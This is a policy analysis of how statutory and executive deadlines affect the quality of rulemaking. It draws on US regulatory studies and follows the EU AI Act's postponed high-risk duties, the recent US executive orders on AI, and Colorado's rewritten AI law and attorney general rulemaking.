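Researchers often judge the quality of ordinary rules by their regulatory impact analyses. *Does OIRA Review Improve the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis?* (McLaughlin and Ellig, 2011) used scores for 45 economically significant rules, nearly all of those that agencies proposed in 2008. Each rule could earn up to five points on each of twelve criteria, such as whether the agency showed that a problem existed, assessed alternatives, estimated costs and benefits, and used the results. The average score was 27 out of 60. The twelve rules with statutory deadlines averaged 22.1, while the 33 without averaged 29.2.

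This apparent harm from deadlines comes from comparing different kinds of rules. Fifteen of the 45 were "transfer" rules, which set how the government spends or collects money, such as Medicare's yearly payment rates for hospitals. Agencies seldom analyze these rules in any depth, and nine of the twelve rules with statutory deadlines were transfer rules. The other 30 were "prescriptive" rules, which tell people or companies what to do. Sorting the individual scores by type reverses the result.

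| Average score out of 60 | With a statutory deadline | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rules | 34.7 (3 rules) | 32.2 (27 rules) |
| Transfer rules | 17.9 (9 rules) | 15.8 (6 rules) |
| All rules | 22.1 (12 rules) | 29.2 (33 rules) |

Within each type, the rules with deadlines scored about two points higher. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance, so it is not evidence that deadlines improve analysis. But comparing rules of the same type removes the apparent harm from deadlines. *Does Haste Make Waste in Regulatory Analysis?* (McLaughlin and Ellig, 2010) reports a similar result from a statistical model. Statutory deadlines were associated with scores 7.6 points lower before the model accounted for transfer rules, and a negligible 0.8 points higher afterwards.

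The three prescriptive rules with statutory deadlines covered fuel economy for cars, the safety of railroad tank cars, and refuges in coal mines. Three rules are far too few to settle whether deadlines weaken the analysis behind safety rules, the main question for people who want a deadline for AI rules.

Interim final rules take effect before the public can criticize the analysis behind them. In *Presidential Priorities, Congressional Control, and the Quality of Regulatory Analysis*, Ellig and Conover found that two groups of these rules had significantly weaker analysis than other economically significant rules: homeland security rules under George W. Bush and health insurance rules under Barack Obama's Affordable Care Act. They attribute this to very tight deadlines combined with presidential priorities, and think neither would have had the same effect alone.

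That explanation is plausible, because officials have little reason to study alternatives to a policy the president has already promised, and they can use a tight deadline as an excuse not to. But the subject and procedure of these rules were also unusual, and the White House was impatient, so it is hard to say how much another six months would have improved the analysis. The finding applies best when a legislature sets a short deadline for a president's signature policy.

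Case studies show more directly what agencies leave out. McLaughlin and Ellig cite two 1987 articles by the legal scholar Alden Abbott, who described deadlines that led agencies to go without data on risks to people or the environment, or to decide before they had finished their risk assessments. These cases show that deadlines can cut deliberation short, but not how often, because Abbott was arguing against deadlines and chose cases that illustrated the harm.

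All the scores measure an agency's analysis, not what its rule achieved. McLaughlin and Ellig think bad analysis and bad rules probably often go together, since an agency that considered no alternatives can hardly know it picked the best one. They note that testing this would require studying what rules did after they took effect.

### Rules rushed at the end of an administration

An outgoing administration can't extend its deadline, so officials hurry to finish rules before the next president takes over. Critics call the rules issued between the election and the inauguration "midnight regulations". In May 2008, the Bush administration tried to limit the rush by telling agencies to propose by June 1, and complete by November 1, any rule they wanted to finish before the president left office.

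Ellig, McLaughlin and Morrall report in *Regulating at Midnight* (The Regulatory Review) that midnight regulations scored slightly lower than other rules, but the difference was not statistically significant. Midnight regulations proposed after June 1 had significantly worse analysis, and agencies were less likely to show that they had used it. Rules proposed after June 1 and left for the Obama administration to finish also scored lower on use of analysis. In the 2011 data, six prescriptive rules that were both proposed late and finished at midnight averaged 26.2 points, compared with 34 for the other 24.

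Finishing late therefore seems to do little harm if the agency did the analysis earlier. McLaughlin and Ellig suggest that the June date may even have improved the year's rules by getting agencies to finish more proposals before the rush. This would support setting an early deadline for the draft as well as a final one for the rule. However, agencies did not miss the June date at random. A rule may have been late because its subject was difficult, its data were poor or nobody senior cared about it until the election approached, and any of these could lower its score. The data also come from a single administration that was trying to restrain itself.

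### Comments and court challenges

Deadlines also reduce the public's part in rulemaking. Using records from 1983 to 2003, Gersen and O'Connell found that significant rules with deadlines had fewer comment periods. This adds to the effect of interim final rules, because even an agency that publishes a draft is less likely to seek a second round of comments after revising it.

Fewer comment periods don't necessarily mean that officials learned less, since a second round may repeat the first. Deadlines may also not be the cause, because an agency might have skipped a round of comments on an urgent rule anyway. But the data on drug reviews support the idea that deadlines reduce consultation, because advisory committee meetings also became less common once the FDA had deadlines.

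Courts are more likely to set aside at least part of a rule that an agency finished quickly. Carrigan and Mills, who also linked broader teams to faster rulemaking, found this pattern in rules that agencies submitted for White House review between 2007 and 2010. The risk was more than seven percentage points higher for rules finished one standard deviation faster (a measure of the typical spread around the average). If a typical rule had a 10 percent chance of losing in court, one finished that much faster would have a chance of about 17 percent.

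Disputed rules tend to take longer and attract more lawsuits, so one would expect slow rules to lose more often, which makes the opposite finding more convincing. But some rules are fast because an agency skips notice and comment, and courts can strike down a rule for that reason alone. Others are fast because an administration wants them badly, which may also make opponents more willing to sue.

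The study also measures speed regardless of its cause. Adding one more type of specialist to the core team was associated with a reduction of more than 30 percent in the time needed. An agency that works faster because of its mix of specialists differs from one that stops gathering evidence because a deadline is near. If working quickly carries some legal risk even when the work is well organized, rushing to meet a deadline could carry more, but Carrigan and Mills did not test this.

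### Whether extra time helps

Some evidence suggests that more time makes rules better. Rules made more slowly survive more often in court, and the FDA consulted outside experts more when it had no deadline. But longer White House reviews had no clear benefit. In McLaughlin and Ellig's 2010 paper, each additional day of review was associated with 0.044 more points in a rule's score, or about 1.3 points for an extra month. The relationship disappeared once they accounted for transfer rules, which the White House reviews only briefly.

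They warn against concluding that the reviews are useless. A rule that sits untouched for thirty days and then gets one day of attention counts as a 31-day review, and White House staff often gave advice before the official review began. The data therefore measure the length of the official review, not how long anyone worked on the rule. Agencies also hold back some rules for political reasons, as Potter described, which adds time but not much thought.

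Estimates of how much time deadlines take away differ. In their 2008 article, Gersen and O'Connell reported that significant rules took an average of 427 days with a deadline and 528 days without one, a gap of more than three months. In a later letter covering 1995 to 2008, they put the gap at three weeks. If the smaller figure is closer to the truth, the average deadline hardly shortens the work, and any harm probably comes from the steps agencies skip and from what happens in the final weeks.

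A deadline can only affect people who would otherwise have taken longer. Carpenter and colleagues compare it to a dean's rule that professors spend no more than 30 minutes grading each paper. If professors used to spend 15 minutes, nothing changes, but if they used to spend an hour, students may get less feedback. A generous deadline might therefore prevent endless delay with little loss of quality, but it would damage work that needs longer.

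A longer deadline might not remove the final rush. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved close to the deadline had more safety warnings and withdrawals, whether the FDA had six months for a priority drug or ten to twelve for a standard one. If lack of time were the main cause, the problem should be smaller for standard drugs, but the two types differ in other ways, so this is only a rough test. Extra months would help most if reviewers used them to hold advisory meetings and draft labels earlier.

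## Deadlines in the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act set deadlines for companies to comply with new rules, and earlier deadlines for officials and standards committees to write the details. The officials and committees missed most of theirs, so in 2026 legislators gave the companies more time.

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties begin in stages. A few bans applied from February 2, 2025. Duties for companies that offer general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, followed on August 2, 2025. Most of the remaining duties were due on August 2, 2026, including those for high-risk systems in listed uses such as hiring, education, policing and border control. The duties for high-risk AI built into products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, were due on August 2, 2027.

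The Act describes the high-risk duties only in general terms. For example, a provider must manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight, but the Act does not specify how much testing is enough. The EU has written product law this way since 1985, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission, the EU's executive, asks private standards bodies for a technical standard, reviews the result and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the law. Companies can comply in other ways, but they must then show that their method is good enough.

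Companies also needed the Commission's guidelines to tell whether a borderline system was high-risk. Each member country had to name authorities to enforce the Act and to approve the outside bodies that inspect some systems. For general-purpose models, a code of practice was to serve much of the purpose of a standard. Almost every duty therefore depended on a document or an appointment that companies did not control.

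### What arrived, and when

| Step | Original due date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | One took legal effect on October 14, 2026; the rest were unfinished that month |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | May 2, 2025 | Came out on July 10, 2025 |
| Naming of national authorities | August 2, 2025 | Late in some countries; EU legislators still cited the delay in July 2026 |
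| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | February 2, 2026 | Still a draft in July 2026 |
| Template for monitoring systems after sale | February 2, 2026 | Now voluntary and due September 2, 2027 |
| National test programs ("sandboxes") | August 2, 2026 | Now due August 2, 2027 |

The code of practice had the shortest delay, about ten weeks. Independent experts drafted it with nearly 1,000 participants and published three drafts, which is fairly good evidence of deliberation. It came out only 23 days before the duties it explained took effect, but those duties still began on schedule. Legislators had eased the start. Models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 10* (2025), and the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models for the first year.

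The standards did much worse. The Commission requested them in May 2023, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), more than a year before the Act was final, so the committee started work from a law that legislators were still negotiating. In June 2025, after the first deadline had passed, the Commission updated its request and set a new deadline for that August, a strangely short extension for work this far behind. The committee missed that deadline too. Euronews (2025) reported that a senior official at the Dutch data protection authority had warned in December 2024 that a lot of work remained, so the problem was visible some 20 months before the high-risk duties were due.

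In October 2025, the two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, decided to speed up work on the standards. A small group would finish the drafts, and if the public consultation went well, the bodies would skip the formal vote that normally follows. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) states that they would then address the consultation's comments in the next version of each standard. Outsiders could still comment before publication, but their comments could not improve the version that companies had to use first. The American interim final rule has much the same weakness. CMS reported that several members of the technical committee warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN and CENELEC called the shortcut exceptional and temporary.

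### From a condition to a date

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in a package known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its consultations had shown that delays in standards, guidance and national appointments could raise costs and slow innovation, and it wanted to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. Companies with systems in the listed uses would have had six months to comply once the Commission confirmed that the support was ready, and makers of regulated products would have had twelve. If that confirmation never came, the duties would have applied from December 2, 2027, for listed uses and August 2, 2028, for products.

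The Commission's plan set an exit condition, with final dates in case the condition was not met. The European Parliament replaced this with fixed dates alone. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives predictability and legal certainty as the reasons. Both are real advantages, since a company can plan for a date much more easily than for a decision the Commission might make at any time. A condition would also have given the people writing the standards some influence over when the duties began. But Parliament chose the latest dates possible under the Commission's plan, so the duties will no longer start early if the standards are ready early.

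Negotiators for Parliament and the member governments reached a deal on May 7, 2026, and the Council, which represents the governments, adopted it on June 29. The amendment was published on July 24 and took effect three days later. *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, from the law firm Garrigues, described the publication as coming at "the very last minute". The amendment extended the compliance deadlines by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for regulated products.

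The original Act took more than three years from proposal to publication, while the amendment took eight months. The approaching deadline probably explains much of the difference. If legislators had not acted by August 2, the high-risk duties would have applied to companies that had no standards to follow, which few people in the negotiations wanted. As with Colorado's AI law, the deadline got legislators to vote, but postponement was the easiest thing for them to agree on.

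### The arguments over postponement

The European Parliament and Council's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), justifies the delay on the grounds that late standards and late national authorities had made compliance more expensive than expected, and that keeping the original date was not worth the likely rise in costs. Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the amendment through Parliament, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that the aim was legal certainty "while preserving the AI Act's architecture". Banks welcomed the delay, Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

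This argument is strong for small companies. Without a standard, a firm has to interpret the Act itself, pay for testing and documents based on that interpretation, and perhaps redo the work when the standard appears. Large firms can absorb that cost more easily. The outside inspections were a harder problem, because a company can't get a certificate until an inspection body has been approved to issue one.

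But the general-purpose duties started on time without official standards. As of October 2026, European Parliament Research notes, the Commission had not even requested standards for those models, and it pointed companies to the code of practice. Legislators could have treated high-risk systems the same way, by starting the duties in August 2026 and holding back fines for a year. This approach would have suited high-risk systems less well, since they come from many firms and reach even more users, while general-purpose models come from a fairly small number of companies with large legal departments. Still, companies would have had to begin some of the work, and authorities would have seen where the rules were unclear.

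The delay hurts people whom high-risk systems misjudge, such as job applicants rejected by a biased tool. Other laws, including those on discrimination and data protection, still cover some of these harms, but the Act's own protections will arrive at least 16 months late for listed uses and much later for some systems.

The Act largely exempts systems that are already on the market when the high-risk requirements take effect, unless their design changes significantly. The exemption was in the original Act, but postponing the date extends it to systems that companies launch in the extra months. The amendment also specifies that once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model, it may keep selling more without new certification. A firm that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and leaves the design essentially unchanged for five years could sell it to private employers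 throughout that time without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Many AI products change too often for the exemption to last, but firms now have a reason to launch before the date and avoid significant changes afterwards.

Some of the institutions that caused the delay also benefited from it. Governments that had been slow to name authorities helped approve a postponement for which their slowness was a stated reason. The Commission, which was late with its guidelines, proposed giving companies more time and faced no penalty. The amendment left in place the Commission's duty to issue guidelines on classifying high-risk systems by February 2, 2026, although that date had already passed. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes the guidelines as still a draft when the amendment came out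 in July.

It is unclear whether anyone stalled on purpose. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards. Companies that will have to follow a standard have a motive to delay it. But a committee that works by consensus, on a new subject and from an unfinished law, could easily run this late without anyone wanting a delay.

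### The deliberation behind the delay

The Commission consulted companies and other interested groups before it proposed the amendment, and the EU's data protection authorities gave a joint opinion in January 2026. The Commission relied on a short staff document instead of carrying out a full impact assessment. As a result, the public record contains little analysis comparing a 16-month delay with a shorter one, or with letting the rules start without fines.

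The Ombudsman has criticized the Commission for similar shortcuts on proposals other than the AI amendment. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making* reports that the Ombudsman found maladministration in the handling of several fast-tracked proposals, including one to simplify companies' duties to check their supply chains for environmental and social harm. The Commission had not properly explained or documented why it bypassed normal steps.

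Legislators also changed the draft. The Commission had wanted to excuse companies from a registration duty if they sell systems in areas the Act lists as high-risk but have concluded that their own systems are not. The law firm Freshfields reports that negotiators dropped this proposal, so these companies must still register, though with less paperwork. The final text also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main regime and into separate machinery law, to which the Commission must add comparable safety requirements. It gave the EU's AI Office detailed powers to inspect and fine companies. It also weakened companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI. They must now support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The amendment cites evidence that the stricter duty burdened smaller firms. This is one of the few changes it ties to something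 officials had learned since 2024.

The postponed duties barely changed. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) sees this as the main failure in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels only gave itself more time. Someone who thinks the requirements are right would see no need to rewrite them and would judge the delay mainly by whether it lets the standards catch up, as it was meant to.

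The first standard, EN 18286, covers companies' internal systems for managing quality. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as a change to "everything". According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standards bodies adopted it on July 12, but it took legal effect only on October 14, after the Commission had reviewed and cited it. This supports the case for delay, because companies could not have relied on any standard on the old start date of August 2. But it is weak evidence of whether the delay helped, since the committee had nearly finished this standard before the new dates became law.

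The other standards, which cover matters such as risk management, logging and cybersecurity, were still in development in October. The Commission's original proposal would have given companies six months to prepare for listed uses after the support was ready, and EN 18286 needed another three months between adoption and legal effect. Allowing roughly the same time for the remaining standards, the committee would have to adopt them by about March 2, 2027, nine months before the duties for listed uses begin on December 2, 2027. For regulated products, with twelve months to prepare, the deadline for adoption would be early May 2027. Meeting those dates is possible, but they leave much less time than a 16-month postponement suggests. The Commission's guidance on monitoring systems after sale is also due only three months before the duties for listed uses begin.

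The extra time weakens the argument for skipping the formal vote on standards. If the committee uses some of it to answer comments before publication, the delay will have improved the rules in a way that outsiders can check. Outsiders may struggle to check much else. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for one working group's minutes and the experts' affiliations, the responsible department replied that it had no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly. The Commission told the Ombudsman that its officials attend the committee's meetings and that about a dozen of them reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. The European Ombudsman's decision of November 25, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review meaningful, but urged the Commission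 to press the standards bodies to be more open.

### A second postponement elsewhere

The AI Act's new dates could be postponed again, as happened with the EU's deforestation law. That law requires companies that sell goods such as coffee, cocoa, beef and wood in the EU to show that the goods did not come from recently cleared forest. It was due to apply to large and medium-sized companies from December 30, 2024. Late that year, after complaints that companies and exporting countries were not ready, legislators postponed it by twelve months without changing the requirements. In 2025 the Commission reported that its computer system might not handle the expected volume of declarations, and legislators postponed the law again, to December 30, 2026. They also simplified the duties, dropped printed products such as books, and ordered a further review.

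The first extra year evidently did not solve the practical problems, and the second postponement reopened the law's substance as well as its date. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money that their slower competitors had not. The AI Act, by contrast, has been postponed only once so far, and its remaining obstacle, the standards, is easier to identify. But companies have seen the EU move the other law's deadline twice, and some will reasonably wait before spending much on the new AI deadlines. If enough of them wait, they will be unready in late 2027 and will have a good argument for another delay.

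### The dates that held

Much of the Act started on time. On August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the rules already in effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). On the same day, chatbots had to start identifying themselves as AI, and users of deepfakes had to label them. Companies whose systems were already generating synthetic content got four more months, until December 2, to add marks that computers can detect.

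On December 2, a ban also began to apply to "nudification" apps, which produce realistic sexual images of people without their consent, and to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*). Members of Parliament had added the nudification ban to their negotiating position only that March, so it went from amendment to binding law in about nine months.

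Legislators worked through difficult cases despite the speed. The amendment's preamble excludes cartoons, medical images and clothing try-on apps that people use with consent, and explains what counts as a realistic image. The ban had wide support and few defenders of the practice to slow it down. Legislators also didn't tie it to a technical standard, though they could have. A general-purpose image generator is legal only if it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against this use, a test about as vague as many of the high-risk duties. Legislators listed examples of safeguards, such as filters and training a model to refuse, and left the rest to authorities and courts.

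## Deadlines in American AI policy

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so most of its AI deadlines come from presidents and states. Presidents set theirs by executive order, and the White House usually decides for itself whether agencies have met them. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on what agencies publish to judge whether the deadlines were met.

### Orders from 2019 to 2023

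In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), Stanford researchers Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho looked for public evidence that agencies had completed the tasks required by two executive orders on AI, from 2019 and 2020, and a 2020 law on the government's own use of AI. They could confirm fewer than 40 percent of the tasks. For example, 88 percent of the agencies examined had failed to provide a required plan identifying their powers to regulate AI. Agencies may have done some of the other work without publishing it, so the true completion rate was probably higher.

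President Biden's order of October 30, 2023 was much larger, with 150 requirements listed in Stanford's tracker. On the order's first anniversary, the White House announced that agencies had finished on schedule all of the more than 100 tasks due by then. That is far better than the 47 percent that Atherley found for deadlines set by Congress, but the White House was assessing its own agencies, and most of the tasks were reports and guidance, which are easier to finish than binding rules.

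Still, some of the work was open to inspection. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft guide to the risks of generative AI in April 2024, took comments, and released the final version on July 26, the order's 270-day deadline. Outsiders could then see what had changed between the two versions.

An executive order can get work done quickly, but the next president can cancel it with little delay. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Yet some of the tasks in a June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

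### The December 2025 order on state laws

Trump's order of December 11, 2025 aimed to stop states from regulating AI heavily. It gave the Justice Department 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The department set up the task force in January. The order gave two other agencies 90 days, until March 11, 2026. The Commerce Department was to publish a list of burdensome state laws and explain how it would withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI.

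Axios reported in April 2026, under the headline "Trump's Missed AI Deadlines", that agencies had missed their March 11 deadlines. A delay at Commerce could also delay the Federal Communications Commission, whose 90-day period to open a proceeding on a national disclosure standard did not start until Commerce identified the state laws.

The Justice Department could act without the list. In April, a large AI developer sued to overturn Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the department intervened on the developer's side, according to *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). The order had already described that law as "excessive State regulation". The order was therefore used to put pressure on states while the list, which was meant to identify the objectionable laws and explain the objections, was overdue.

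By mid-July the administration had also issued a proposal against state AI laws, though it is unclear whether this counts toward the March tasks. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the proposal specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado had repealed that law, the proposal's main example, two months earlier.

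### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order on frontier models and cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service lists nine tasks under the order. Five were due within 30 days, by July 2, and three within 60 days, by August 1. The ninth, giving priority to prosecuting crimes committed with AI, had no deadline.

One of the 30-day tasks was for the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for this in its 2027 budget, and the order provided no new funding. An agency can meet such a deadline by announcing a clearinghouse, but it needs much longer to agree on who shares what and who is liable if something leaks. Another task was to "prioritize" the defense of certain computer systems. An agency can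 report such tasks as done on almost any date.

The main 60-day task was to design a voluntary framework under which AI companies could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials also had to devise a classified method of measuring a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and decide how capable a model must be for the framework to cover it. The order did not define the covered models itself. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) warned that the threshold might never become public and that developers might have to ask the government whether their models met it.

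The White House said the framework was complete by August 1, but did not publish it. This appears to be an improvement on March, when the tasks were late.

| Orders | Deadlines | Reported results | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 and 2020 | Various | Stanford researchers confirmed fewer than 40% of tasks, including those in a 2020 law | Often nothing |
| October 2023 | Mostly within a year | More than 100 tasks on time, according to the White House | Several drafts and final guides |
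| December 2025 | 30 and 90 days for the main tasks | Task force formed in January; March 11 tasks missed | The Justice Department's intervention in court |
| June 2026 | 30 and 60 days | Framework complete by August 1, according to the White House | Neither the framework nor the classified benchmarks |

There is a reasonable case for keeping part of this work secret, because a published test could show attackers which abilities the government worries about most, and developers could adjust their models to score just below the threshold. But these risks don't explain why the rest of the framework should be secret. Latham & Watkins point out that companies deciding whether to take part need to know how the government will protect their trade secrets, what access it wants and how it will choose trusted partners. These are ordinary administrative terms, and if companies have seen them, publishing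 them would mainly inform everyone else.

Earlier drafts of the order reportedly allowed up to 90 days for the government's review, and officials edited the order in response to industry concerns, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The final order allows 30 days. Officials may have had evidence that a month is enough to test a model, or companies may simply have disliked waiting. The Congressional Research Service lists among the framework's weaknesses that the review may be too short to identify risks. Outsiders cannot check whether the framework addresses that concern.

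An unpublished document that arrives on time shows that officials met a deadline, but not that they deliberated in a way others can observe. They may have thought very carefully, but outsiders can't tell a careful framework from a hurried one if neither is published. Without revealing the test, the government could fix much of this by publishing the administrative terms, naming the groups it consulted, explaining why it chose 30 days over 90, and showing the classified parts to the relevant committees in Congress.

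### What Colorado did with its extra time

Colorado's lawmakers argued in public about the state's AI law for much of the two years after Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024. When he signed it, Polis wrote that the law would "create a complex compliance regime" and urged legislators to amend it in line with "evidence based findings", as Argento and Gordon (2026), of the law firm Littler, recount. The law was originally due to take effect on February 1, 2026, which gave legislators more than twenty months to amend it.

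Senator Robert Rodriguez, the law's sponsor, led a task force that tried to fix it in time for the 2025 session. He withdrew his bill when few participants supported it, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). The outlet belongs to the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, whose president later sat on the governor's working group. At the special session that August, lawmakers proposed four different amendments in six days, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2025). Two competing rewrites failed because lawmakers disagreed about who should pay when an AI system discriminates, so they settled for the delay to June 30, 2026.

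In October 2025, Polis convened a working group that met privately, often with business and technology groups on one side and civil-rights and labor groups on the other. It met more often once the 2026 session began. On March 17, Polis announced that the group had unanimously agreed on a plan. The special-session bill would have made developers and users of AI jointly liable, so that either might have to pay for the other's mistakes. The group instead proposed dividing liability by each one's share of the fault, and excusing developers when customers used their systems in ways the developers had not intended.

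This is fairly good evidence for the postponement. If the first start date had held, the old law would have taken effect a little over six weeks before the group agreed. People who had been stuck for almost two years used the extra time to compare two ways of assigning liability and settle on one. But an approaching deadline also seems to have helped, and they might have agreed in January if the law had still been due to start on February 1.

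Legislators then made two changes to the plan the group had negotiated, both in favor of consumers. The group wanted to give companies 90 days to correct a violation before facing penalties, but the law gives them 60. The law also cancels contract terms that make someone else pay for a company's own discrimination, while the group would have left contracts between developers and users alone. Legislators acted quickly, though, as the bill was before the legislature on May 1 and passed on May 12, according to Digital Policy Alert.

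By then the June 30 date had lost much of its force. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the old law on April 27. Legislators passed the replacement anyway, probably in part because the regular session was ending, and a legislature can't extend its session as easily as it can postpone a law. They may also have wanted a law that could survive the lawsuit.

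Federal pressure probably influenced the rewrite, but the timing limits how much it can explain. Polis convened the working group two months before Trump's December order, and the group agreed on its plan before the developer sued. Reed Smith noted that the White House had already threatened in the summer of 2025 to withhold money from states with comprehensive AI laws, so some of the pressure predated the order. But Polis and many companies had objected to the law from the day he signed it.

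The new law drops the old one's central duties but applies to more technologies. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Marmor and colleagues explain that such a tool no longer has to draw inferences from data, so software that only checks whether an answer falls within a set range could qualify. Companies must tell people when they use such a tool. If a decision goes against someone, the company must explain the tool's role within 30 days, and the person can correct false data and ask for human review where that is "commercially reasonable". Lenders and insurers that already follow certain similar rules do not have to repeat the same work.

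These accommodations suggest that legislators learned how the law would fit with existing rules. They couldn't learn how the 2024 law worked in practice, because it never took effect. Some companies and schools had warned that appeals against AI decisions would take up most of their staff's time, but that prediction was never tested. Colorado could have started the law with light enforcement, counted the appeals and then narrowed its requirements. That would have produced the kind of evidence Polis asked for, but companies would have had to prepare for requirements that might soon change.

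### Colorado's rules for January 1, 2027

The replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), set another deadline by requiring the attorney general to adopt detailed rules by January 1, 2027, the same day that companies' duties begin. That left the attorney general about seven and a half months from the governor's signature, while federal agencies usually need one to two years for notice and comment. If the attorney general adopts the rules on the last permitted day, companies will have no time to study them before their duties begin.

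Attorney General Phil Weiser responded by setting a series of earlier dates, which his office lists in *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office published a paper with questions and took informal comments until July 13. It issued draft rules on August 11, asked for comments by September 4 and promised a revised draft by September 23. It also added to its work by choosing to write rules for a new chatbot law that didn't require them.

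The revised draft is dated October 6, which is 13 days later than promised. That left 20 days instead of 33 before the public hearing on October 26. The delay was small, and the process was still much more open than that of the governor's working group. The office posts comments online and adds them to the official record, so anyone can compare what people asked for with what changed.

The comments changed the draft. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, acknowledged several improvements. The biggest remaining dispute is about when a tool has "materially influenced" a decision. The draft presumes it has if the tool's result concerned the person affected by the decision, a human reviewer saw that result, and the final decision was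 consistent with it. If a tool recommends rejecting a loan and a bank officer sees the recommendation and rejects the loan, the draft would presume the tool materially influenced the decision unless the bank could show otherwise, for example with evidence that the officer had independently reviewed substantial information.

Crenshaw objects that this confuses agreement with influence, since a well-trained officer will often agree with an accurate tool. That is true, but the applicant cannot know why the officer agreed, and the bank can. Putting the burden of proof on the bank seems reasonable if the bank can meet it without unreasonable cost. The revised draft helps by listing the kinds of evidence that count. Consumer groups wanted more protection, and a lawyer from EPIC, a privacy organization, testified at the October hearing.

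Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups also called the timetable too tight. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' duties under them or, failing that, a grace period or staggered dates. If the rules became final in December 2026, a twelve-month delay would mean those duties started almost two years after the original law's first start date. Weiser's office offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw replied that this promise does not bind future enforcement. Crenshaw also complained that the office had published no dollar estimate of compliance costs, which is a fair criticism of the deliberation behind the rules.

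The promise is weaker still because Weiser, who is term-limited, leaves office days after the rules are due. Jena Griswold, who won the November election to succeed him, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*, will decide how strictly to enforce the rules. As with the deadlines that MacDonald and McGrath studied in Congress, the due date lets one set of officials finish the rules before another takes over. The law itself protects companies better, because it gives them 60 days to correct a violation unless it was knowing or repeated. That right lasts until 2030 and already works much like a grace period.

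Zweifel-Keegan (2026) wrote in *A view from DC* that, as of November 20, 2026, the law was still due to start on January 1, 2027. Lawyers disagree about how firm that date is. Davis Polk (2026) read the law as taking effect then only if the attorney general finishes the rules in time. In the bill's section on developers, their duties simply apply "on and after January 1, 2027". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) added that the lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could still delay the law.

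### The proposed pause on state AI laws

While Colorado was rewriting its law, members of Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. To fit the Senate's budget rules, senators tied the ban to federal broadband money instead. Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to shorten it to five years, but Blackburn then withdrew her support. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

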